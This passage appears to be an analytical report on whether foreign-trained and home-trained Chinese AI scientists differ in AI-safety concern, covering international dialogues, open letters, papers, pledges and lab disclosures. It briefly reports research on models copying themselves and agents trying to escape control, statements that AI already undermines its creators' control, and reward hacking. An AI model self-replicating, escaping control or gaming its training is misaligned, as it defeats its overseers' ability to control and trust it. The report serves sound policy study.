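The table covers only six people, two returnees and four who are or seem to be home-trained. Chen and Zhang, who issued or signed the strongest warnings, are both in the home-trained group. If training made no difference and any two of the six were equally likely to give the strongest warnings, there would be a 40 percent chance that both were home-trained (six of the 15 possible pairs). If Tang's signature also counts as a warning, the chance that all three would be home-trained is 20 percent.

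Even a perfect split, with warnings from all four home-trained people and from neither returnee, would occur by chance one time in 15. Filling in the three missing rows would help, since a perfect split among four returnees and five home-trained people would occur by chance only one time in 126. But a perfect split is unlikely, and nine people are too few to detect a moderate difference.

These calculations also overstate the evidence because they treat the six people as independent. All four home-trained people work at two companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, where colleagues may hold similar opinions and use the same communications department. The two returnees work at two other companies, so the table compares four employers as much as two kinds of education.

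Relying on prominent people can also skew the comparison, and adding more executives wouldn't fix that. Companies are unlikely to choose a chief scientist or public speaker who would embarrass them. A returnee who came home deeply worried about AI might have turned down such a role, or might work well below Yao's level and never give an interview.

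## International dialogues and open letters

Academics and the heads of state-backed institutes can speak about AI risk more freely than company executives. Since 2023, about two dozen of them and a few executives have signed warnings with Western scientists at private meetings. Most of the Chinese signatories whose degrees are known trained abroad, but this majority comes entirely from people aged about 60 or more. Several came home before AI safety was an organised field, so their years abroad probably helped them get invited more than it made them worried about AI risk. The companies behind China's best-known models have mostly not taken part.

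### Five meetings since 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the main channel. Andrew Yao founded the series with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, and the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings, and each one ends with a joint statement.

| Meeting | What the signatories agreed | Signatories working in China |
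|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | AI may pose an existential risk, and governments should coordinate to prevent the worst outcomes | 4, none at a company |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | 13, of whom 4 at companies |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good, and states should prepare for emergencies and fund ways to verify safety claims | 11 or 12, of whom 1 at a company |
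| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine their creators' control, so developers should have to prove their models are safe | 15, of whom 2 at companies |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | States should work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, among others |

The counts use the signatory lists that IDAIS publishes. Its Venice list leaves out Ya-Qin Zhang, but the partner organisation's record in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes him. IDAIS dates the first meeting to 31 October, which may be when it released the statement, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October.

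The first statement was the broadest. Its signatories saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether, according to the text in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The London statement was mostly about misuse, but listed loss of control among the "broader set of risks ahead". Its signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints its full text in Chinese and English.

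One of the London proposals was a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, that would require sufficiently dangerous models to be tested before release and could delay them. The signatories thought delay mattered most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all release open-weight models, so the rule Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang asked for could constrain the Chinese industry more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

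### Who signs

Twenty-five people working in China signed at least one of the first four statements. The table sorts them by main employer and by where they earned their highest degree. It leaves out two signatories based in Europe, Chen Xin of ETH Zurich and Yang-Hui He of the London Institute.

| Employer | Highest degree from abroad | Highest degree from mainland China | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
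| Universities | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Xu Wei, Yang Yaodong, He Tianxing | Pan Xudong | Gao Qiqi |
| State-backed institutes | Zhang Hongjiang, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie | Huang Tiejun, Yi Zeng | Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Chao, Wei Kai, Hu Naying |
| Companies | Li Hang, Zhu Yibo, Tian Suning | Tang Jie, Peng Zhang, Tian Tian | |
| Non-profits | | | Brian Tse |

Thirteen of the 19 people with confirmed degrees, or 68 percent, took their highest degree abroad. The share of all 25 could be from 52 to 76 percent, depending on where the other six took theirs. Counting only degrees also leaves out work abroad. If that were included, Tse, for example, would be a returnee because of his time in Oxford, wherever he graduated.

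University staff account for most of the imbalance. Of the eight whose degrees are confirmed, seven trained abroad, while the six company signatories are evenly split. Tang and Peng Zhang of Z.ai and Tian Tian, who runs the AI security company RealAI, are or appear to be home-trained. Li Hang, then head of research at ByteDance, studied in Japan. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Shanghai start-up StepFun, took a doctorate in California, and Tian Suning, an investor, took one in Texas. This split gives no indication that companies favour returnees when choosing whom to send, but six people are too few to show that training makes no difference.

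Two of China's best-known AI scientists, both with foreign doctorates, aren't on these lists. Wen Gao, who in 2024 called AGI a distant possibility, has doctorates from Harbin and Tokyo. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, earned his doctorate in Colorado. He attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped host, but IDAIS doesn't list him as a signatory.

### Age, contacts and a fair baseline

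The comparison looks very different after accounting for age. Seven of the 19 are about 60 or older: Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang, Li Hang, Tian Suning and Ya-Qin Zhang. All seven took their highest degree abroad. Of the other 12, six took theirs abroad and six in China.

Older Chinese scientists had good reason to study abroad. China awarded its first doctorates only in the early 1980s, and for years afterwards an ambitious student would usually have tried to get one in America, Europe or Japan. A group of equally eminent Chinese physicists or chemists of that age would probably also include many returnees.

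Nobody appears to have counted foreign degrees among senior Chinese AI scientists, so any baseline is a guess. If half of comparable scientists had foreign degrees, a random group of 19 would include 13 or more of them about 8 percent of the time. If 60 percent had them, the chance would be 31 percent. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence of over-representation, even before allowing for how people get invited.

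This evidence is weaker still because the signatories were invited and aren't independent of each other. Yao heads both Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xu Wei and He Tianxing, who also have foreign doctorates, work at both. Three more signatories came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has helped host the dialogues. Organisers naturally start with people they know, and a three-day discussion in English would be tiring for a scientist who rarely speaks it. A home-trained professor with the same opinions and no foreign friends might never be invited.

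The older returnees also probably left too early to have picked up their concern about AI safety abroad. Zhang Hongjiang left Silicon Valley in 1999 and Yao moved to Tsinghua in 2004, while Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and OpenAI was founded in 2015. Most of the work on AI safety didn't exist when the two men moved, though they did bring contacts, good English and the standing to be heard when it appeared. Yao isn't a typical returnee, because he was born in Shanghai but grew up in Taiwan and had never studied on the mainland.

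The younger signatories could more plausibly have encountered AI safety ideas abroad. He Tianxing at MIT and Lu Chaochao at Cambridge were doctoral students when people in Western computer science departments were already debating AI risk. Pan Xudong, however, did his doctorate at Fudan in Shanghai and signed the same statement on AI deception.

### Home-trained scientists who warned early

Yi Zeng earned his doctorate in Beijing and has probably warned more foreign audiences about human extinction than any other Chinese scientist. He has briefed the United Nations Security Council and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. He also directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety, according to Singer and colleagues. He didn't need a foreign degree to encounter these ideas or take them seriously, though most home-trained researchers don't have his access to international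 meetings.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also has a Chinese doctorate. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his interest in AI risk to a 2015 article on machines that might surpass the human brain. He was mostly hopeful then, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

Six years later Huang and Gao co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI, so both had thought about the same arguments before taking their later positions. Huang signed a call for a pause in 2023, while Gao, the one with a foreign doctorate as well as a Chinese one, treated the subject as remote. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since Huang has also tended to put AGI around 2045, and he said in 2025 that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

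Zhang Bo, the oldest of the researchers who warned early about AI, helped found Tsinghua's AI group in 1978. He spent two years at the University of Illinois around that time, which would make him a returnee under Shanghai's rules, but he has spent the rest of his career in Beijing. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he told an audience at Wuzhen that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers couldn't explain or reliably direct neural networks, and he was thinking mainly of deepfakes and fraud. He has also warned repeatedly about machines that surpass people. He has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

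Zhou had much more foreign experience than any of these three, with over a decade at IBM in the United States. He says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he began to discuss safety publicly only recently, later than the home-trained scientists did.

Zhou's laboratory does some of the best safety research in China, while BAAI under Huang has produced rather little, despite his call to invest as much in responding to risks as in development. Ranking the two men by their speeches alone would wrongly put Huang first. Neither man sets his institute's budget alone, however, and two institutes are too few to show whether a foreign career makes a director more likely to fund safety research.

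Both men's ideas also draw partly on Western writing. The 2021 paper divides the sources of danger much as earlier Western papers did. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance together along a 45-degree line, an image he introduced soon after METR, the American testing organisation, published a similar graph. He may have taken the image from METR, in which case he found it by reading in Shanghai rather than through anything he learned at IBM.

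Chinese scientists' public statements about AI risk can be hard to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts may comment on safety to appear far-sighted and world-class, especially if they took up the subject late and say little of substance. It considers an attempt to deceive foreigners much less likely, because the scientists made most of their remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

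### Open letters

Signing an open letter requires no invitation or travel, so signatures should depend less on personal contacts than attendance at a dialogue does. Nobody appears to have recorded where every Chinese signatory trained, but the prominent signatories include both foreign-trained and home-trained researchers.

- **Pause letter, March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Huang signed, and later claimed, implausibly, that the letter had delayed GPT-5.
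- **Extinction-risk statement, May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Yi Zeng signed, and so did Ya-Qin Zhang, who has an American doctorate.
- **Red-lines call, September 2025:** Some 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* mentions Baidu among the companies whose current or former staff signed, which might mean one retired executive.
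- **Superintelligence Statement, October 2025:** Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed this call for a ban.

Of these four people, only Ya-Qin Zhang has a foreign degree. The sample is much too small and hand-picked to suggest that home-trained scientists sign more often, but it casts doubt on the idea that Chinese support for these letters comes mainly from returnees. All four also signed at least one IDAIS statement, so the letters and dialogues are not independent samples.

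A missing signature is weak evidence of a researcher's views. Three of the four organisers or letters had obvious American connections, so a scientist at a state institute might agree with a letter and still decide that signing wasn't worth the trouble. The letters also differed in content, and someone could consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but think that a six-month pause would achieve nothing.

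### The same people in other channels

Several other dialogues deal with AI, and some are older than IDAIS. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These talks have focused more on national security than on how to train safe models.

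Discussion of losing control of AI has since moved closer to government. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe an unofficial trip to China in the spring, on which they discussed the topic with Chinese counterparts. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing soon afterwards and agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. In the same period, two Chinese AI researchers joined an event on safety cooperation that the American senator Bernie Sanders convened (Wang, 2026, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*).

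The scientific projects involve much the same group. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have been senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a review, chaired by Bengio, of research on AI's abilities and dangers. Yi Zeng sat on the expert panel for the 2025 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a separate list of research priorities in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The list's successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed a meeting on 18–19 May 2026. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Zhou and Tse were on the steering committee.

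The list of dialogues makes China's safety community look bigger than it is. Andrew Yao, a returnee, appears in IDAIS, the international report, the Singapore project and the China AI Safety and Development Association, so a count of seats would include him four times.

The association has the closest ties to the government. Its organisers launched it at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of universities, government-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. It represents China abroad and advises the government. The British institute, which it formally resembles, tests models itself. In mid-2025 the association showed few signs of doing so, though several member institutions do.

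One member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to speak for development. They also suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. A returnee who becomes prominent in the association may therefore have been useful in diplomacy. The types of member they describe don't include model-building companies, so the association would affect an engineer at Moonshot only indirectly, for example if a member's dangerous-capability tests became compulsory.

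### Whether the ideas reach lab staff

Only four of the 25 IDAIS signatories worked at companies that build large models: two at Z.ai, one at ByteDance and one at StepFun. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent or 01.AI was on the first four lists. Contact was somewhat wider than the lists suggest, because the scientists also presented their statements to Chinese chief executives in Beijing and to senior technology executives in Shanghai. IDAIS doesn't name these executives, and the briefings don't show whether they passed the arguments on to their engineers.

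Teaching is a more promising route. Yao runs Tsinghua's College of AI and the institute behind the Yao Class. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the Safe AI Forum's chief executive led a delegation to the college in March 2026 to discuss safety. Yang Yaodong heads an alignment group at Peking University, and Tang has been a Tsinghua professor and Z.ai's chief scientist. Their students can join a lab with some knowledge of AI safety and no foreign experience, though no one seems to have checked how many do.

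Some participants continued the discussion in Chinese. Shortly after the Beijing meeting, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang took part in a panel for The Intellectual, a popular-science outlet on WeChat. Bit Wise published a translation in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024). Zhang said he had once heard that 95 percent of research spending on nuclear power equipment went to safety. He asked whether the share for AI should be 10 or 15 percent, since "this technology may also lead to human extinction".

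In the published highlights, Li, the only company researcher on the panel, talked about talent, the market for small models and the commercial reasons for releasing a model openly. He said the best company would never make its model open, but the third or fourth might, to gain an advantage. All three men had signed the red lines and spent years abroad, but they emphasized different things, roughly as their jobs would predict.

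Staff who ignore such panels can still read about AI risk in the Chinese press. Bit Wise notes that Chinese outlets quickly translate interviews with figures such as Bengio, Russell and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In September 2026 the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, ran an account of three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, was warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Even home-trained researchers who have never met a foreigner can now hardly avoid the idea that AI might endanger humanity.

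The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which carries a *New York Times* report, says that many people in China see warnings about AI's dangers as remote and distinctly Western. It contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop with the view in Beijing that the authorities could shut the system down, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. Visitors to the labs in the spring found similar confidence in the government. Officials may be more worried, since The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described.

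### Worried experts and busy labs

In June 2026 WIRED published Will Knight's report "I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too". Knight had been to BAAI's annual conference in Beijing, and later told a WIRED podcast that safety was a very big theme there and came up often when he visited labs and companies. His account seems to contradict the findings of the group that toured the labs only weeks earlier, which found that researchers had little to say about long-term danger.

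Knight and the earlier visitors disagree less than it seems, because they heard similar worries. People told Knight they were concerned about AI agents hacking other systems, misbehaving or setting off a crash in financial markets. He said that people in China were less taken with AGI than Americans were, and wanted agents to be reliable because reliable agents are worth more. The earlier visitors had also heard about misbehaving agents but found little interest in superintelligence, and Knight's account doesn't really suggest otherwise.

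The setting also matters, because a journalist who goes to safety sessions at a conference like BAAI's will meet people who care about safety. BAAI also invited foreign scientists. One of the two Turing Award winners who spoke at its opening ceremony was Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer, who discussed AI and security (Liu, 2026, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*). The most quoted line from Knight's report, that AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment, came from Stephen Casper of MIT.

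Knight did meet Chinese researchers with severe concerns. A professor at Fudan showed him work on agents that, with a little nudging, copy themselves to other machines, look for resources and try to escape control. The professor wanted American partners to help prevent this. But Knight doesn't say on the podcast where any of these people trained, so his trip is no more useful than the spring tour for comparing returnees with home-trained researchers.

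Senior academics' views are probably a poor guide to views inside the labs. Senior academics are older, they don't face deadlines to release models, and many advise the government, which gives them an outlet for concern that ordinary engineers lack. After the 2026 World AI Conference, Asia Society doubted that even these academics' policy proposals on loss of control would get far, because regulators still focus on content.

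A signature may settle little, even inside a company that takes part. Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed the Beijing red lines, which would rule out AI that improves itself autonomously. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The two positions may be compatible if people approve each round of training, but they would be much harder to reconcile if the model decided for itself what to learn next.

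## Research papers, conferences and company safety documents

Researchers in China now publish several times as many AI safety papers as they did in 2024, and home-trained authors wrote some of the best-known ones. Their references show that these authors know Western safety research, but don't show how they found it. Companies publish much less. Nine leading Chinese developers released safety results for fewer than one model in 25. Labs whose leaders trained in different places have signed the same pledges. Regulation and outside pressure seem to explain these documents better than hiring does.

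### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI keeps the main count of Chinese AI safety papers. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it included papers that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied a frontier model, usually a large general-purpose model or one built for scientific research. The topics range from alignment and tests for dangerous abilities to watermarks and deepfake detection. Concordia AI left out papers on smaller models, even when they were relevant to safety.

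| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 (average) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 (average) |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The two latest figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which summarises Concordia AI's July 2026 report. Each covers a single month, and output rises around conference deadlines, so the growth rate is uncertain. Still, an increase from 15 to 57 is too large to be seasonal.

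Part of the growth may have little to do with concern about AI. Large models have become ordinary research material, so a specialist in fooling image classifiers who switches to chatbots is now counted. The total is also a poor measure of work on loss of control, since it gives a paper on watermarking the same weight as one on models that seek power.

Concordia AI also lists key research groups. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three of these papers. Authors in those positions usually guided the work. Eleven groups qualified. Brian Tse later told The Cognitive Revolution that the 2025 edition documented about 31 groups. The 2026 edition lists 28, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote roughly one paper in ten, is presumably among the other eight, which would leave at most seven at companies.

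The count therefore mostly measures the work of academics, who don't decide when companies such as Moonshot release models. But it could help answer the question about returnees. *The State of AI Safety in China* points to a public database of the papers and their senior authors. Researchers could look up where those authors earned their degrees and compare them with senior authors on other Chinese machine-learning papers. This would provide a much larger sample than a handful of executives.

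### Four papers and the work they build on

A team at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* in 2024. Its first author, Pan Xudong, and senior author, Yang Min, both earned their doctorates at Fudan. OpenAI and Google had already tested their own models for self-replication and reported low risk. The Fudan team gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools for running commands on a computer, then told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half of its trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90 percent.

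The result is less alarming than the title, because the models had access to their own weights and nobody was trying to stop them. The team still made a real contribution by examining, in models anyone can download, a danger that American companies had tested for privately. Other Chinese researchers have since tried to quantify the risk of self-replication by AI agents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Pan and Yang could have learned about the American tests from the companies' published documents.

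At Peking University, Ji Jiaming and other students worked on *Aligner* (2024) with Yang Yaodong, who has a doctorate from University College London. *Aligner* draws partly on an OpenAI paper about whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The Peking team trained a small model to rewrite a larger model's answers to be safer and more helpful, so a developer could improve the answers without retraining the larger model.

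The Peking paper appeared less than two months after OpenAI's, so someone in the group was clearly following OpenAI closely. That could have been Yang, who had British contacts, or a student who had never left China.

ByteDance provides the company example. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu looked for a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that OpenAI and others had used to make chatbots helpful and polite. That method needs examples of good answers, which are expensive to collect. The ByteDance team used only bad ones, and its training combined three goals:

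- make the harmful answers less likely;
- teach the model to respond to harmful requests with unrelated text;
- keep its answers to ordinary requests close to what they were before.

The Center for AI Safety included a ByteDance paper on unlearning in its list of the best safety papers of 2023. In one experiment, unlearning reduced harmful output more than the standard method did, using about 2 percent of the computing time.

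All three ByteDance authors have American doctorates, but they aren't returnees, because the company's safety researchers were based in the United States. A Chinese company can hire foreign-trained safety researchers by opening an office near them, but its engineers in Beijing may be hardly aware of them.

Microsoft Research Asia's attempt to improve on Constitutional AI is the hardest of the four to classify. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's training method, in which a model criticises its answers against written principles. The Beijing lab and its partner instead built a library of safety guidelines and combined them with the user's request. The researchers may have heard about Constitutional AI from American colleagues at Microsoft or simply read Anthropic's paper, and their affiliations don't show which.

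### What a citation can show

A reference to an OpenAI paper shows that at least one author knew of it, but the other authors may never have opened it, and a referee may have asked for the reference. A missing reference is just as hard to interpret, since an engineer at DeepSeek could read every system card Anthropic publishes and never write a paper that cites one.

Shared vocabulary is another sign of contact with AI safety ideas. OpenAI popularised the word "superalignment" in 2023 for the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. By early 2025, Chinese papers on superalignment were a headline item in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The word almost certainly came from OpenAI, but researchers could have learned it in California, in a Beijing seminar or from a translated blog post.

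Similar findings are weaker evidence of contact than similar wording. Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages, and Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, said the report's findings "rhyme" with those of Western labs. The researchers may have chosen their tests after reading Western work. But models built in similar ways should have similar faults, so researchers who hadn't read that work could reach similar findings.

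### Conferences and the NeurIPS dispute

Researchers in China write a large share of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. In March 2026, NeurIPS put some of the contact these conferences provide at risk by announcing that it would refuse papers from organisations under American sanctions. These included the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Senior researchers resigned in protest and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

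The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, went further and stopped accepting applications for money to attend the conference. It also accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", in a statement quoted in Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

NeurIPS soon apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations, and reworded the policy to match those of other international conferences. But The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the association still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists, and that Chinese scholars were debating whether to take part.

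The penalty mostly affects academics, who depend on official grants and assessments. ByteDance can pay for its engineers to travel, and its managers care more about benchmark scores than a professional association's opinion. Home-trained academics probably lose more than returnees, since returnees already have contacts abroad.

Visas have been an obstacle for longer. NeurIPS usually meets in North America, and in 2025 it added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some attendees had struggled to get visas. ICLR met that year in Singapore, which Chinese citizens can visit for up to 30 days without a visa. NeurIPS chose Sydney for 2026. Returnees who kept a long-term American visa or residence permit have an advantage only when the conference is in the United States.

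All three conferences publish their papers online, so people who stay at home mainly miss the workshops and private conversations, where a Google researcher, for example, might admit that a safety test didn't work. This should matter less to lab staff, some of whom told visitors they no longer went to conferences for ideas.

Safety events inside China partly make up for it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes Shanghai's World AI Conference, which also hosts Concordia AI's own safety forum, as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. At the 2026 forum, Yoshua Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson joined Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan to discuss open models and AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Engineers at MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai, could have attended without leaving the city.

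Courses may reach further into the labs than panels do. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that lab employees often take the safety courses run by their Chinese community group. They were appealing for donations and partners, so they had a reason to emphasise their reach. If they're right, some engineers are learning about safety in China while already working on models.

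### Pledges and a risk framework

Companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Z.ai signed first, followed later by MiniMax and 01.AI. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI is a returnee, while the leaders of the other two companies appear to be home-trained, so signing didn't depend on a leader having studied abroad.

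Signing didn't lead quickly to publication either. In 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published such frameworks, and none was Chinese.

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 is even less informative, because *anquan* tests can be about politics. China Media Project describes sample questions that one of the main bodies behind the national standard helped write, and that were marketed as a supplement to it. The questions check whether a model will say that advocating human rights can threaten state power, or that academic research and public art can be forms of terrorism. They don't test whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

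In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a document much closer to a Western safety framework. It covers severe risks from general-purpose AI and sets two kinds of threshold. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a "red line" means the risk is unacceptable. A companion study tested more than 20 models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Several models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red line.

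This is the best case for a link between foreign experience and a lab's documents. Zhou, the laboratory's director, and Tse have both worked abroad. But the laboratory has a research mission, and Concordia AI exists to promote safety. Neither is under the same commercial pressure as Moonshot or Z.ai to release the next model quickly. A home-trained director with the same mission and partner might have produced much the same framework.

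### What companies publish about their models

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results:

- 31 releases (3.6 percent) had a published safety result for that particular model.
- Nine of those results (1.1 percent of releases) were available by launch.
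- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a test result for the model. The companies may also have tested privately, and a count of releases treats minor variants and flagship models equally. Even so, some companies on the list are led by returnees and others by home-trained people, and disclosure is very low across the whole group. A breakdown by company would allow a better comparison.

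The table lists some of the labs' public records alongside the little that is known about their staff. Its 2026 entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot come from the headlines of Concordia AI's briefs, which give the subject but not how much work was done.

| Lab | Training of leaders or staff | Public safety record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Researchers mostly home-trained | December 2024 pledge; measures against reward hacking in agents (2026) |
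| Z.ai | Leaders appear home-trained | Seoul commitments; December 2024 pledge; staged release of GLM-5.3 (2026) |
| Moonshot | Returnee chief executive | Limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks (2026) |
| ByteDance Seed | Returnee head | New safety department (2026) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Returnee director | Risk framework; about one in ten Chinese frontier safety papers |

Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing the task. DeepSeek would want to prevent it even if nobody there cared about long-term risk, because an agent that cheats is a bad product. Apart from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the labs in the table don't divide neatly by where their researchers trained. Each has taken at least one step that a safety researcher would welcome, and none appears to publish nearly as much on safety as Anthropic or OpenAI.

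Referees for DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 complained that the manuscript contained too little about safety tests, according to an editorial in the journal. The company then added a section that described its tests and compared R1 with rival models. The same largely home-trained team wrote both versions, and it made the change in response to referees who had the power to reject the paper.

### Regulators and foreign customers

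Chinese regulators can require more of labs than a journal can, but so far their requirements have mainly concerned content. Asia Society found that labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, already consider the rules burdensome, and give little priority to loss of control. Some people there argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, because labs short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. That argument supports Chinese companies' case for looser restrictions, but testing does use chips that could otherwise train models.

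Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, said in an interview quoted in ChinAI that China doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Zhang, China relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government. If so, individual researchers' views could make the most difference here, and a lab's mix of foreign-trained and home-trained hires might matter.

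A returnee can also influence the rules for everyone. Zhou chairs a new standards group on AI safety, and one of its vice-chairs is a researcher from an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has since published a 90-page study of the dangers of autonomous agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. If that work becomes a binding standard, it will also apply to home-trained engineers at DeepSeek.

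Asia Society reports that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and depend increasingly on demand abroad. That dependence should also let foreign customers push companies towards disclosure, but the SemiAnalysis figures suggest that they haven't insisted on published safety results, perhaps because they choose models mainly on price and performance. American customers may soon have a reason to ask for these results. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that the Trump administration is considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models.

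ByteDance's case shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In October 2026 its Seed team announced a department called Alignment & Preparedness, the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI lab, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Returnees may have influenced the decision, since Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, came from Google, but he had arrived in early 2025, well over a year before the announcement. China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control only the month before, and ByteDance's agents were becoming more capable, either of which could also have prompted the decision.

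*China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Seed wants to recruit ten researchers from around the world. That is a large team by local standards, since CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Many of the recruits may well come from American or British labs. If so, a later survey would find that Seed's returnees knew and cared more about safety than their colleagues did, because the company had decided to work on safety and hired them for it.

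## Studies of returnees outside AI, and what a hiring mix can change

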